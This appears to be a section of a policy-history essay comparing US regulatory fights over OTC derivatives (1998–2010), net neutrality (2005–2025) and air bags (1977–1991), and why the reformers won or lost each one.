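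But the release left existing exemptions in place, which addressed much of this. In July, Born (1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*) told a House committee that her staff had looked for signs of market disruption and found none. She did not believe that a "robust, multi-trillion dollar market" was so fragile that an official inquiry would upset it. Three senior officials' public statement that the CFTC might lack jurisdiction probably unsettled traders at least as much as the release's questions did.

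Born also pointed out that the other regulators had contradicted themselves. In 1994 the Working Group had assured Congress that the CFTC could add conditions to its swap exemption if necessary. In March 1998, Rubin declined GAO's suggestion that the group study how dealers treated customers, writing that each agency would "continue to decide its appropriate role". When the CFTC did so eight weeks later, Rubin objected.

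Some of the administration's staff found the Treasury's case weak. Sarah Rosen, an adviser at the White House's National Economic Council, read its draft testimony that summer and wrote that it "sounds like Treasury wants to protect the traders from regulation". If merely discussing a rule could do such harm, she argued, officials could never discuss regulating any market. She also asked what would happen if a big pension plan lost heavily on derivatives while the government was still studying them.

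The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC drafted a bill to stop the CFTC. The bill, which became H.R. 4062, would have required the agency to get the Treasury Secretary's approval even to propose a rule on swaps. Born argued that it might also block fraud cases like the one against Bankers Trust. The other agencies would have remained free to write their own derivatives rules, and two of them had already proposed some.

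### Long-Term Capital Management and the moratorium

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and the very rich, with two Nobel laureates among its partners. It bet mainly that small gaps between the prices of similar securities would close. Because the gaps were small, it had to borrow heavily to make substantial profits. At the start of 1998 it held more than $25 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, and derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion.

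Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998, and frightened investors moved into the safest assets, which widened the gaps. The fund lost more than $4 billion that year. Its derivatives were spread among dozens of banks, each of which knew its own contracts with the fund but not the total. If the fund had collapsed, they would all have tried to sell similar positions at once. On September 23 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main creditors together, and 14 firms put in $3.6 billion to take the fund over.

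This looked like the test that Greenspan had predicted in May, but Congress moved away from regulation. One week after the rescue, the chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, asked the Working Group to study derivatives and recommend legislation. One of them, Senator Richard Lugar, later told a Senate hearing that they had acted after the turmoil in Russia and at the fund, and because the CFTC had hinted it might regulate these contracts on its own. He listed Born's questions among the sources of instability.

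The comment period on the release ended on October 13. Eight days later President Clinton signed a large spending bill that barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until March 30, 1999, and froze the legal status of existing swaps. This was milder than H.R. 4062, since it lasted less than six months and gave the Treasury no veto, but it was enough to end the inquiry. Born left office in June 1999.

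The shock had less effect than reformers might have hoped, partly because the rescue worked. Creditors paid for it, no bank failed, and markets recovered within months. The episode could also be blamed on banks lending carelessly to one fund, a problem that better credit checks would fix. The Working Group reached roughly this conclusion in its April 1999 report on hedge funds, which proposed more disclosure but no direct regulation of the funds. While officials were drafting the report, Douglas Elmendorf, an economist at the White House, recommended blaming financial innovation for outrunning the rules. He doubted how much this explained, but called it "a convenient argument because it absolves us of regulating badly in the past".

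Lawmakers also had to choose whose expertise to trust, and Rubin and Greenspan had a far stronger reputation than the CFTC. In February 1999 Time put the two men and Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, on its cover as "The Committee to Save the World" for their handling of the financial crises abroad. The CFTC had regulated futures since 1974, but it was a small agency best known for overseeing contracts on corn and pork bellies.

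### The regulators agree

The study the chairmen had requested appeared in November 1999. By then Summers was Treasury Secretary and William Rainer had replaced Born, so the four agencies could agree. Two weeks before publication, Williams (1999), a White House economist, told a colleague in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives* that officials had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences.

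In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the Working Group recommended that Congress remove most financial swaps between large, experienced parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. It gave three main reasons: these parties did not need the protection that small investors do, the interest rate and currency markets were too large to manipulate easily by trading swaps, and most dealers already belonged to groups that banking or securities regulators supervised in some way. It also saw "no compelling evidence of problems" with privately negotiated swaps that would justify regulation under the Act.

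They wanted to keep contracts on physical goods in limited supply, such as metals and farm products, out of the exemption because traders had tried to corner those markets before. They also wanted Congress to legalize clearing houses for swaps, under federal supervision.

The first two reasons are reasonable, although the Bankers Trust cases show that a large company can be misled too. None of the three fully answers GAO's 1994 warning that the failure of one big dealer could drag down others. The Working Group's answer to that danger, clearing houses, was a good one, but it proposed only to permit them. Dealers earned more from private contracts whose prices customers could not easily compare, so they had little reason to switch. Two years after the law changed, Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, found that neither clearing houses nor exchanges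 had replaced much of the existing dealer market.

### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act

A bill based on the recommendations went through three House committees in the summer of 2000. The House passed it on October 19 by 377 votes to 4, under a procedure that limits debate and forbids floor amendments. The Senate version never reached a vote. Phil Gramm, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wanted firmer limits on the SEC as well as the CFTC, and the negotiations lasted until December.

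The final text appeared as a new bill on December 14. The next day Congress folded it into a spending bill needed to keep parts of the government running, which the House approved by 292 to 60 and the Senate by unanimous consent. Clinton signed it on December 21. The core of the Act had been public for more than a year, and almost the whole House had already voted for it. Critics often say that the Act was hidden in a spending bill, but that is fair only for the last changes, including the limits on the SEC, which few members can have read.

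The Act sorted derivatives by what they were based on.

| Based on | Rules for large participants trading privately |
|---|---|
| Interest rates, currencies and other financial measures | Outside the CFTC's authority |
| Energy, metals and other non-farm goods | Mostly exempt, but some rules against fraud and manipulation still applied |
| Farm products | Must trade on a regulated exchange |

The exemption in the second row went further than the Working Group had advised. The group had wanted metals and energy to stay under the Commodity Exchange Act, with the CFTC free to grant exemptions. Enron, a large dealer in energy derivatives, benefited from the change and collapsed a year later because of accounting fraud. The 2000 Act also barred the SEC from writing rules to prevent fraud in swaps tied to securities, though the SEC could still prosecute fraud afterward.

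Finally, the Act overrode state laws against gambling and bucket shops. Bucket shops let customers bet on the price of shares or grain without anyone buying them, and many states had banned them, along with other kinds of gambling, by the early twentieth century. A swap can look much the same to a judge, since neither party has to own anything the contract refers to. Federal law already protected swaps that met the CFTC's 1993 conditions from these state bans. The 2000 Act extended that protection to the contracts it took out of federal regulation, leaving only general laws against fraud. CAN-SPAM later replaced strict state rules on email with a weaker federal one, but here Congress put almost nothing in place of the state rules.

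### Did the Act contribute to the crisis of 2008?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded in 2011 that the Act was a "key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". It reported that the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives had grown from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Born was one of the Commission's ten members, and four of the others dissented from its report.

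The best evidence for the Commission's view is AIG, the insurance company. A unit of AIG sold credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a bond or loan fails. Unlike with ordinary insurance, sellers did not have to hold reserves and buyers did not need to own the bond. AIG had promised to cover about $79 billion of mortgage-related products. When house prices fell and rating agencies downgraded AIG, its contracts required it to hand over cash it did not have, and the government rescued it in September 2008. A rule requiring collateral from the start would have made AIG sell much less of this protection or stop sooner. Regulators also did not know who owed what to whom when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that week, which added to the panic.

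Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent at the time, also blamed the preemption clause. He argued that the old state laws would have treated a credit default swap as gambling if the buyer had no stake in the bond.

Defenders of the Act have several good replies. The CFTC had exempted most swaps in 1993, so the Act largely confirmed an existing exemption, and the market had more than doubled between the end of 1994 and mid-1997 under the old law. The growth figures are notional, and by the 3 percent rule the contracts outstanding in June 2008 were worth about $20 trillion. Most of these contracts were interest-rate swaps, which caused little trouble. Bad home loans and short-term borrowing caused most of the failures among banks and mortgage lenders. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, could have examined the unit's risks more closely but did not.

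The Act probably made one part of the crisis worse but didn't cause it. Losses on mortgages would have been severe under any derivatives law. But between 2000 and 2008 no agency could have required AIG to post collateral on its swaps, or dealers to report theirs, without a new statute. It is much less certain that regulators would have used such a power. The officials who stopped Born in 1998 did not change their view of regulation, and most of their successors shared it.

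Clinton said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and that he had been wrong to listen to them. Summers told the Commission that the framework was "manifestly inadequate" by 2008, but that people could not necessarily have foreseen the risks years earlier. Rubin said he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's opposition had been insurmountable.

### Who wanted rules in 1998 and in 2010

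There was probably no reform coalition in 1998. Born had the support of her agency's staff, two GAO reports and a few sympathetic members of Congress. She did not ask for binding rules, and told the House committee that the CFTC had no views, "tentative or otherwise", on whether it needed any. No large consumer group, labor union or investors' organization campaigned for her inquiry. The people whom a derivatives failure could hurt, such as members of pension plans, did not know they were at risk.

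The users of derivatives, who might have wanted protection from dealers, did not form a constituency for regulation either. The Investment Company Institute's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), a letter from the mutual fund industry, urged the CFTC to consider any changes very carefully. Securities dealers disagreed with the agency in their own comment letter, the Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998).

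The futures exchanges came closest to being allies of the reformers. They competed with the swap dealers and had to follow rules that the dealers escaped, so they could have gained from regulating swaps. But they found it easier to ask for less regulation of themselves. The chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange complained in testimony, reported by the financial news service Mondo Visione, that regulators would let private dealers trade futures on single stocks while banning them on his exchange. Congress responded by deregulating both sides. The 2000 Act legalized single-stock futures and gave exchanges the option of lighter rules, so the one split within business ended without helping the reformers.

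By 2009 almost all of this had changed. More than 200 consumer, labor, civil rights and investor groups had formed Americans for Financial Reform, which lobbied full time for new financial rules. Gary Gensler, who had promoted the 2000 Act as a Treasury official, now chaired the CFTC and pressed Congress to undo much of it. Summers now worked at the White House, for an administration that had proposed regulating the whole market. Clearing houses and exchanges stood to gain business from a rule that would send swaps through them.

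Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010, repealed most of the 2000 exemptions and mandated many of the measures Born had asked about in 1998. Dealers had to register, hold capital, and report trades to central databases. Standardized swaps had to go through clearing houses and, where possible, trade on exchanges or similar platforms. The CFTC got authority over most swaps, and the SEC over those tied to individual securities.

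It is hard to say how much of this Americans for Financial Reform achieved, because the crisis produced both the coalition and the votes. Its best-known cause was a new consumer protection agency, and derivatives were too technical for most of its members. The bill passed the Senate by 60 to 39, so it probably could not have lost much support and still passed. Reformers also reduced some of the opposition from business. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*, nonfinancial companies that use derivatives to hedge commercial risks got an exemption from the clearing requirement. A manufacturer with an ordinary interest-rate swap, like the one in the table above, could carry on much as before, and dealers could no longer use these more sympathetic companies to argue against the requirement.

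Title VII did not restore the states' role, and it barred them from regulating swaps as insurance, the approach Dinallo had wanted to try. One of its tougher provisions would have made banks move some of their riskier swaps into separately funded affiliates, but Congress repealed most of it four years later, in a December 2014 spending bill.

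## Net neutrality: rules won at an agency and lost again, 2005 to 2025

Brooksley Born's inquiry into derivatives had almost no organized support, whereas the campaign for net neutrality had millions of supporters, the backing of several of the world's richest companies and, on three occasions, a majority at the agency in charge, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Even so, there was no federal net neutrality rule at the end of 2025.

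Under net neutrality, a company selling internet access may not block a lawful website, slow it down (throttling), or take payment to deliver one site's traffic ahead of another's (paid prioritization). Supporters worry because access providers often compete with the sites they carry. Comcast, for example, sells television and so in effect competes with Netflix. Many households have only one or two fast providers, so they cannot easily leave one that favors some sites over others. Opponents reply that companies have little reason to annoy their customers, that some traffic needs priority (a short delay spoils a video call but not an email), and that networks are expensive to build.

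### Two definitions in one statute

Congress passed the Communications Act in 1934 and amended it in 1996, in the same law that contained Section 230. The act defines two kinds of service, and a company's duties depend on which kind it sells.

- A *telecommunications service* carries information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing it. A company that sells this to the public is a common carrier, like a telephone company. Title II of the Act requires it to charge reasonable rates and not to discriminate.
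- An *information service* offers a capability for acquiring, storing, processing or retrieving information by means of telecommunications. The FCC has little authority over it.

Broadband has features of both a telecommunications service and an information service. It carries data to and from any address the customer types, as a telephone line carries a voice. But providers also look up addresses for their customers and store copies of popular pages, which is a kind of processing.

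In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld that classification by six votes to three in *NCTA v. Brand X*. Under Chevron, a 1984 precedent, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the Court did not decide which reading was better. The agency could also change its reading later. Justice Antonin Scalia, one of the most conservative members of the Court, dissented. He argued that cable companies offered a telecommunications service along with internet access, just as a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's homes offers delivery.

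The president's party normally holds three of the FCC's five seats, so while Chevron deference lasted, a presidential election could change the legal status of an internet connection.

### Fifteen years of reversals

Internet providers did some visible harm before the rules existed. In 2005 the FCC made Madison River, a small telephone company in North Carolina, stop blocking internet calls that competed with its own phone service. In 2007 customers discovered that Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program.

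Reformers tried Congress first. In June 2006 the House rejected a net neutrality amendment by 269 votes to 152, and another failed on an 11 to 11 tie in a Senate committee. The coalition then included both MoveOn, a liberal group, and the Christian Coalition, which had supported Exon's indecency ban. After these defeats it concentrated on the FCC. In 2008 a Republican chairman and two Democrats ordered Comcast to stop interfering with BitTorrent, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in April 2010 that the FCC lacked the authority to do so.

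| Date | Who decided | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | FCC | Adopts rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination | 3–2 |
| January 2014 | D.C. Circuit | Strikes down both rules in *Verizon v. FCC* | 3–0 on this point |
| February 2015 | FCC | Moves broadband to Title II and adopts stricter rules | 3–2 |
| June 2016 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the 2015 rules | 2–1 |
| December 2017 | FCC | Repeals them | 3–2 |
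| May 2018 | Senate | Votes to cancel the repeal; the House never votes | 52–47 |
| October 2019 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the repeal but not its ban on state rules, in *Mozilla v. FCC* | 3–0 and 2–1 |
| April 2024 | FCC | Restores the rules | 3–2 |
| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Strikes them down | 3–0 |

The 2010 rules were a compromise that avoided Title II, and they split the coalition. That August Google, until then one of the campaign's most important allies, had joined Verizon in proposing rules that would mostly exempt mobile networks. Groups such as Free Press denounced the proposal, then criticized the FCC for also being lenient on mobile networks. Verizon also objected to the rules and sued. The court agreed that the FCC had good reasons to worry about how providers would behave, but ruled that it could not treat companies as common carriers after classifying them as something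 else, so any strong rule would now need Title II.

The FCC's new chairman, Tom Wheeler, had once led the trade associations of both the cable and wireless industries. He initially proposed a rule that would have let internet providers make "commercially reasonable" deals to prioritize traffic. In June 2014 the comedian John Oliver attacked the idea for 13 minutes on HBO and asked viewers to write to the FCC, which received nearly 4 million comments that year. President Obama endorsed Title II in November. The 2015 order banned blocking, throttling and paid prioritization, but the FCC declined to use most of its other Title II powers, including the power to set rates.

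Ajit Pai, a former Verizon lawyer who had voted against the 2015 order, became chairman in 2017 and led its repeal. The repeal kept only the requirement that companies disclose their network practices, and left the Federal Trade Commission to punish those that broke their promises, as it already did with privacy policies.

Democrats then tried to undo the repeal with the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by simple majorities. Three Republican senators joined them, but a petition to force a House vote fell well short of the 218 signatures it needed, and President Trump could have vetoed the measure anyway. In 2019 the new Democratic majority in the House voted 232 to 190 for a bill to restore the rules, but the Senate never took it up.

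President Biden's FCC could not act for more than two years because it had two members from each party. The Senate did not confirm Biden's nominee for the fifth seat, Gigi Sohn, a co-founder of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and she withdrew in March 2023. The FCC restored the rules in April 2024, soon after gaining a Democratic majority.

Two months later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. According to SCOTUSblog, courts must now use their own judgment about whether an agency has acted within its authority and may not defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous.

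The trade associations of the telephone, cable and wireless companies had already sued over the restored rules, and a lottery sent the case to the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court in Cincinnati. The court suspended the rules in August 2024 and struck them down on January 2, 2025. Judge Richard Griffin's opinion, *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), began by quoting Section 230's statement that the internet has flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". He concluded that broadband is an information service because providers offer customers the capability to retrieve and use information. Because of Loper Bright, he added, "we can end the FCC's vacillations".

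The Sixth Circuit called its reading of the statute plain. Twenty years earlier Scalia, who also put the text first, had found the opposite reading just as plain, so the statute is probably less clear than either thought. Free Press (2025) and other groups unsuccessfully asked the court to rehear the case, and in August 2025 they decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

### Eighteen million fake comments

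The public sided with the reformers. In a University of Maryland survey in December 2017, 83 percent of respondents, including three-quarters of Republicans, opposed the repeal after reading arguments for and against it. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix supported the rules, as did consumer groups, librarians and many start-ups. The privacy group EPIC backed the 2024 order because, according to its *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), Title II would probably have stopped providers from selling customers' location data without consent.

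The 22 million comments the FCC received on the repeal were poor evidence of public opinion. In May 2021, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published an investigation that found about 18 million of them were fake (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). An industry group called Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fakes. It hired marketing firms to find real supporters of repeal, but firms submitted people's names without their consent. Investigators found no evidence that the internet providers themselves knew of the fraud (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021).

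Even more fake comments, about 9.3 million by the attorney general's count, supported net neutrality. According to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*, about 7.7 million of them apparently came from one 19-year-old college student, who favored the rules and used software to invent the names. The genuine comments were much less evenly divided. Ryan Singel of Stanford, a supporter of the rules, set aside form letters and duplicates in 2018 and found that 99.7 percent of the remaining 800,000 or so comments opposed repeal.

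The fake comments probably didn't change the result. An agency must consider the arguments in comments, but it doesn't count comments as votes, and Pai's majority had made its view clear before they arrived. The fakes still made it easier to dismiss the people who had written their own.

### Why a popular campaign lost

The simplest explanation is that reformers relied on an agency whose majority changes with the presidency and on a new reading of an old statute. They lost the majority, and the Sixth Circuit later rejected the reading. The 2017 repeal is what Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's framework would predict once the coalition that made the rules lost power. In January 2025, Trump similarly revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Sixth Circuit's ruling did more lasting damage than the repeal, because a future FCC majority cannot simply vote the rules back. Reformers now probably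 need an act of Congress.

Reformers may once have had a chance at a statute. In January 2015, weeks before the FCC adopted its stricter rules, the Republican chairmen of the Senate and House commerce committees circulated a bill that would have banned blocking, throttling and paid prioritization. In return, it would have kept the FCC from using Title II and limited its power to add new rules. Most reformers were not interested because they expected the FCC to adopt the same bans within weeks, with more authority behind them. In hindsight this looks like a mistake, but it was a reasonable bet when courts deferred to agencies, and nobody knows whether the bill would have passed. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) lists several bills from 2019 and 2020 that offered a similar bargain, none of which became law.

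Reformers also failed to get their preferred rules through Congress in 2006, 2018 and 2019, partly because the issue had become partisan. Opponents called the rules utility regulation from the 1930s, and Senator Ted Cruz called them "Obamacare for the internet". These labels gave Republican politicians a reason to oppose rules that most of their own voters liked, and few of those voters chose a candidate based on the issue. Reformers won the public argument about fairness and free speech, but judges had to decide whether the FCC had the authority to issue the rules.

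Businesses were split over net neutrality. Every large access provider opposed Title II for two decades because it affected their main business. Websites had less at stake as they grew. In 2017 Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, said net neutrality was no longer the company's main fight because Netflix was now big enough to get the deals it wanted. The small sites and start-ups that most needed protection had the least money for lobbying.

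Timing also mattered, because in Loper Bright the Supreme Court left standing earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under Chevron. If the FCC had restored the rules in 2021 and the D.C. Circuit had upheld them before June 2024, industry would have found them much harder to challenge in court. A Republican majority could still have tried to repeal them in 2025, so reformers might have gained only a year or two.

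### What survived in the states

When the FCC repealed its rules in 2017, it also barred states from adopting their own. The D.C. Circuit struck down this blanket preemption in *Mozilla v. FCC*. The FCC had given up its authority over broadband by classifying it as an information service, and the court held that an agency cannot preempt state law where it has no power to regulate. The industry's victory in the Sixth Circuit therefore also weakened its best protection against state rules.

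California had passed its own net neutrality law in September 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day. The department dropped the case in 2021 after Biden took office, the law took effect that March, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022. The law covers everything in the 2015 rules and also bans some exemptions from data caps. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who has long campaigned for net neutrality, writes that AT&T and Verizon had exempted their own video apps from customers' data caps and quickly stopped once the law was in force (van Schewick (2026), in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*). AT&T ended the practice nationwide because it could not easily vary it by state. California had therefore set a national rule, as its spam law would have done if Congress had not overridden it.

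The federal government has since used funding conditions as another way to stop the states. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) distributes about $42 billion that Congress approved in 2021 to extend broadband to places without it. Since November 2025, its terms have required states not to enforce net neutrality rules, or rules on broadband prices, against companies that receive the money. NTIA tells those companies in *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026) that the states' promise applies "anywhere" they provide service in the state, not only where the grant pays for the network. NTIA argues that such rules threaten the companies' finances and therefore the new networks.

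California's share is $1.4 billion, enough to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. According to van Schewick, the condition would last 14 years and protect three of the state's four major home internet providers. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California was the last state to accept, in November 2026. It sent a letter with its acceptance disputing the condition, and the state's utilities commission wrote that it could not waive its legal duties. NTIA replied that the letter changed nothing in the agreement, according to *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (The Dispute Index, 2026). If NTIA is right, California will keep its law but be unable to enforce it against most of its major home internet providers.

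### Were the warnings right?

Some supporters' predictions look silly now. In February 2018 Senate Democrats warned on Twitter that without net neutrality people would get the internet "one word at a time". After the repeal took effect that June, providers did not block lawful websites on any large scale or sell them fast lanes, and average speeds kept rising. Critics regard this as strong evidence that the rules were unnecessary. The industry groups that won in 2025 also credited light regulation with bringing investment, according to NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC's Title II Order*. This claim is harder to check because the two sides have drawn opposite conclusions from the same companies' spending after 2015.

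Supporters of the rules reply that providers were never really free of them. Washington State's law took effect the same week as the repeal, California's followed in 2021, and lawsuits or elections could have brought back the federal rules, so providers had good reason to behave. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction that repeal would cause harm very hard to disprove.

The harms that supporters can document are smaller or less clearly connected to the repeal. In the summer of 2018 Verizon slowed the connection of Santa Clara County firefighters during what was then California's largest wildfire, and would not restore it until they bought a more expensive plan. The 2015 ban on throttling would probably have allowed this, because the firefighters had used up their data allowance and the slowdown affected all their traffic, though Title II might have given them somewhere to complain.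 Researchers at Northeastern University found mobile carriers slowing down video even when their networks were not busy, but some carriers had started doing so before the repeal.

Providers fought the FCC's rules for more than a decade, though a ban on blocking, throttling and selling priority should have affected them little if they did not want to do those things. They say they objected to Title II because a later FCC could have used it to set their prices. That is a fair concern, and it suggests that the bargain Republicans offered in 2015 would have burdened the companies little while protecting most of what reformers said they wanted.

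## Air bags: a safety rule that survived deregulation, 1977 to 1991

The rule that put air bags in American cars changed direction about as often as the net neutrality rules did. The Reagan administration repealed it in 1981, during a wave of deregulation, but the Supreme Court saved it in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. In the Court's opinion, Justice Byron White (1983) counted some 60 notices in which regulators had imposed, amended, dropped and restored the rule. Congress required air bags by statute in 1991.

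### The 1966 act and the seat belts nobody wore

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused car makers of leaving out safety features to save a few dollars a car. The next year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. A Senate committee had concluded that voluntary standards had "largely failed", so the act required the government to issue mandatory ones. Each standard had to be practicable, objective and necessary for safety. Regulators could consider cost, but a House committee called safety the "paramount purpose" of the bill. The act also let courts review any order "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard, and a court later relied on the word "revoking" to decide a case.

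The first version of Standard 208, in 1967, required seat belts, but most people didn't wear them. So in 1969 regulators proposed passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. Engineers developed two kinds. An air bag inflates from the steering wheel or dashboard when a sensor detects a sudden loss of speed, then deflates. An automatic seat belt is anchored to the door or the frame above it and moves into place by itself.

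As an interim measure, regulators let car makers install ordinary belts with an "ignition interlock", which stopped the car from starting until the people in front buckled up. Most companies chose the interlock. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned it. Congress also reserved the right to veto any crash-protection standard that car makers could meet with something other than seat belts. For the next decade, officials who doubted that the public would accept passive restraints could cite drivers' reaction to the interlock.

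In 1976 President Ford's Transportation Secretary, William Coleman, suspended the passive restraint requirement. He thought the devices were practical and affordable but expected widespread resistance, so he proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars. Within months his successor under President Carter, Brock Adams, dropped the trial and ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984, letting each company choose air bags or automatic belts. An appeals court upheld the order, and Congress did not veto it. But in 1979 the House voted overwhelmingly to cut off money for enforcing it unless buyers could choose manual belts.

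### Repeal and the insurers' lawsuit

Andrew Lewis, Reagan's first Transportation Secretary, began reconsidering the requirement in February 1981, citing the car industry's economic troubles. That October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in Lewis's department that writes car safety standards, repealed it.

NHTSA justified dropping the requirement by citing a change in the car makers' plans, not a failure of air bags. In 1977 it had expected 60 percent of new cars to have air bags, but by 1981 the companies planned to comply in the cheapest way, by putting automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars. Most of these belts would have a buckle, so owners could detach them and leave them that way. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a 5-point rise in belt use, and that so small a benefit would not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

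State Farm, a large car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers sued. Insurers pay for road injuries and deaths, so they gain when cars protect people better. Because they can pass much of that cost on in premiums, they probably had less at stake than the car makers, but still enough to justify funding a long lawsuit. Mothers Against Drunk Drivers, preventive medicine doctors, state insurance commissioners and the Center for Auto Safety, which Nader had helped found, filed briefs on their side. The car makers' trade association and Consumer Alert, a free-market group, joined the government in defending the repeal.

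### An agency must explain why it removes a rule

The car makers argued that repealing a rule is like declining to make one, a decision that courts seldom second-guess. White disagreed, because the 1966 act treated "revoking" a standard the same as "establishing" one. An agency that adopts a rule has judged that the rule serves the purpose Congress set, so if it drops the rule, it has to explain why its judgment changed. White added that new circumstances could justify a stricter rule as easily as deregulation.

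White then set out the test for whether an agency's decision is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency normally fails if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment. Judges may not substitute a policy they prefer or supply reasons that the agency did not give.

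The Court held unanimously that NHTSA failed this test on air bags. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require air bags, which NHTSA's own 1981 analysis still described as sound technology. NHTSA did not mention that option when it explained the repeal. In court, its lawyers argued that air bags were difficult to fit in small cars and risked a public backlash, but White ruled that these arguments came too late.

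The justices split five to four over automatic belts. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with them, and surveys found that 84 percent of people used them, compared with 34 percent for manual belts in the same model. NHTSA discounted these figures because the cars had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. White accepted that this was a matter for the agency's experts, but he thought they had overlooked inertia, since a manual belt protects only someone who remembers to fasten it on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. NHTSA had also failed to explain why it rejected belts that could not be detached.

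Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought NHTSA's explanation was adequate. He noted that the agency's new view seemed related to Reagan's election, and called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reconsidering a rule. The majority did not forbid such reconsideration, but it required a reason consistent with the evidence.

The Court also sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration rather than reinstating the rule, so a better-explained repeal might have survived.

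### Dole's compromise

The new Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a revised rule in July 1984. *Geier v. American Honda*, the 2000 case on state lawsuits over missing air bags, includes a long account of her reasoning. She rejected a rule that only air bags could satisfy. Her department estimated that air bags would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace after a crash, and it knew they could injure children sitting too close. Seat belts were cheaper and, when worn, more effective than air bags alone, but only 12.5 percent of front-seat occupants wore them.

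Dole's rule phased in passive restraints, starting with 10 percent of each company's 1987 cars and reaching all new cars in September 1989. A car with an air bag counted as one and a half cars toward the quota. But the requirement would lapse if two-thirds of the states passed adequate seat-belt laws by the final deadline.

This escape clause gave car makers a reason to campaign for seat-belt laws, and they did. It was awkward for reformers, because each new state law would save lives but bring the federal rule closer to cancellation. Critics who wanted a stricter federal rule challenged Dole's version in court, and the Justice Department defended it. An appeals court let it stand in September 1986, just after the phase-in began.

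Many states passed seat-belt laws, but too few of the laws qualified under Dole's escape clause to end the federal requirement. The state laws still had a large effect. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, by NHTSA's statistician (Kahane 2015), estimates that car safety features of all kinds saved about 4,800 lives in 1984 and 11,300 in 1988, and attributes most of the increase to people starting to use belts their cars already had. Some states would have passed these laws anyway, but the clause probably saved more lives in those years than the passive restraints did.

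Car makers met the federal rule mostly with automatic belts, which were in 91 percent of the 1987 cars that complied, and NHTSA's 1981 fears turned out to be partly right. Researchers checked 253 parked cars with automatic lap-and-shoulder belts and found that owners had unbuckled more than 99 percent of the belts. Another type, an automatic shoulder belt with a separate manual lap belt, usually stayed connected, but many people did not fasten the lap belt. Kahane found that this type cut deaths by 32 percent, compared with 45 percent for an ordinary lap-and-shoulder belt, so someone who always buckled up was often worse off with it. Companies sold about 31 million cars with one type or the other.

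Buyers soon showed that they preferred air bags. Chrysler promised in mid-1988 to switch to them, and by 1991 all the American manufacturers had made driver air bags standard on some popular models. In December 1991 Congress passed a large highway bill that required air bags for both front seats, starting with 1998 cars and 1999 light trucks. Every new car already had both air bags by the 1997 model year, so the statute may have changed little about cars, but it meant that a later Transportation Secretary could not repeal the requirement.

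### Why the rule lasted

The reformers had a business ally with money at stake, the insurance industry. Among the defeated movements, only net neutrality had a comparable partner, the large websites that backed it until they no longer needed it. Insurers could afford the best lawyers, and they stayed interested because they paid claims every year, whether or not car safety was in the news.

Reformers could also point to official figures on deaths. In 1982, 46,300 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents, and as late as July 1980 NHTSA had estimated that passive restraints would save 9,000 lives a year once every car had them. Anyone who wanted to repeal the rule had to explain why that estimate was wrong. The opponents' main arguments, cost and public resentment, were serious but did not do so. Lawmakers who debated gene splicing had no casualties to count, and in 1998 nobody could say what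 an unregulated swaps market would cost. Auto safety reformers could also use the regulator's own experts against it.

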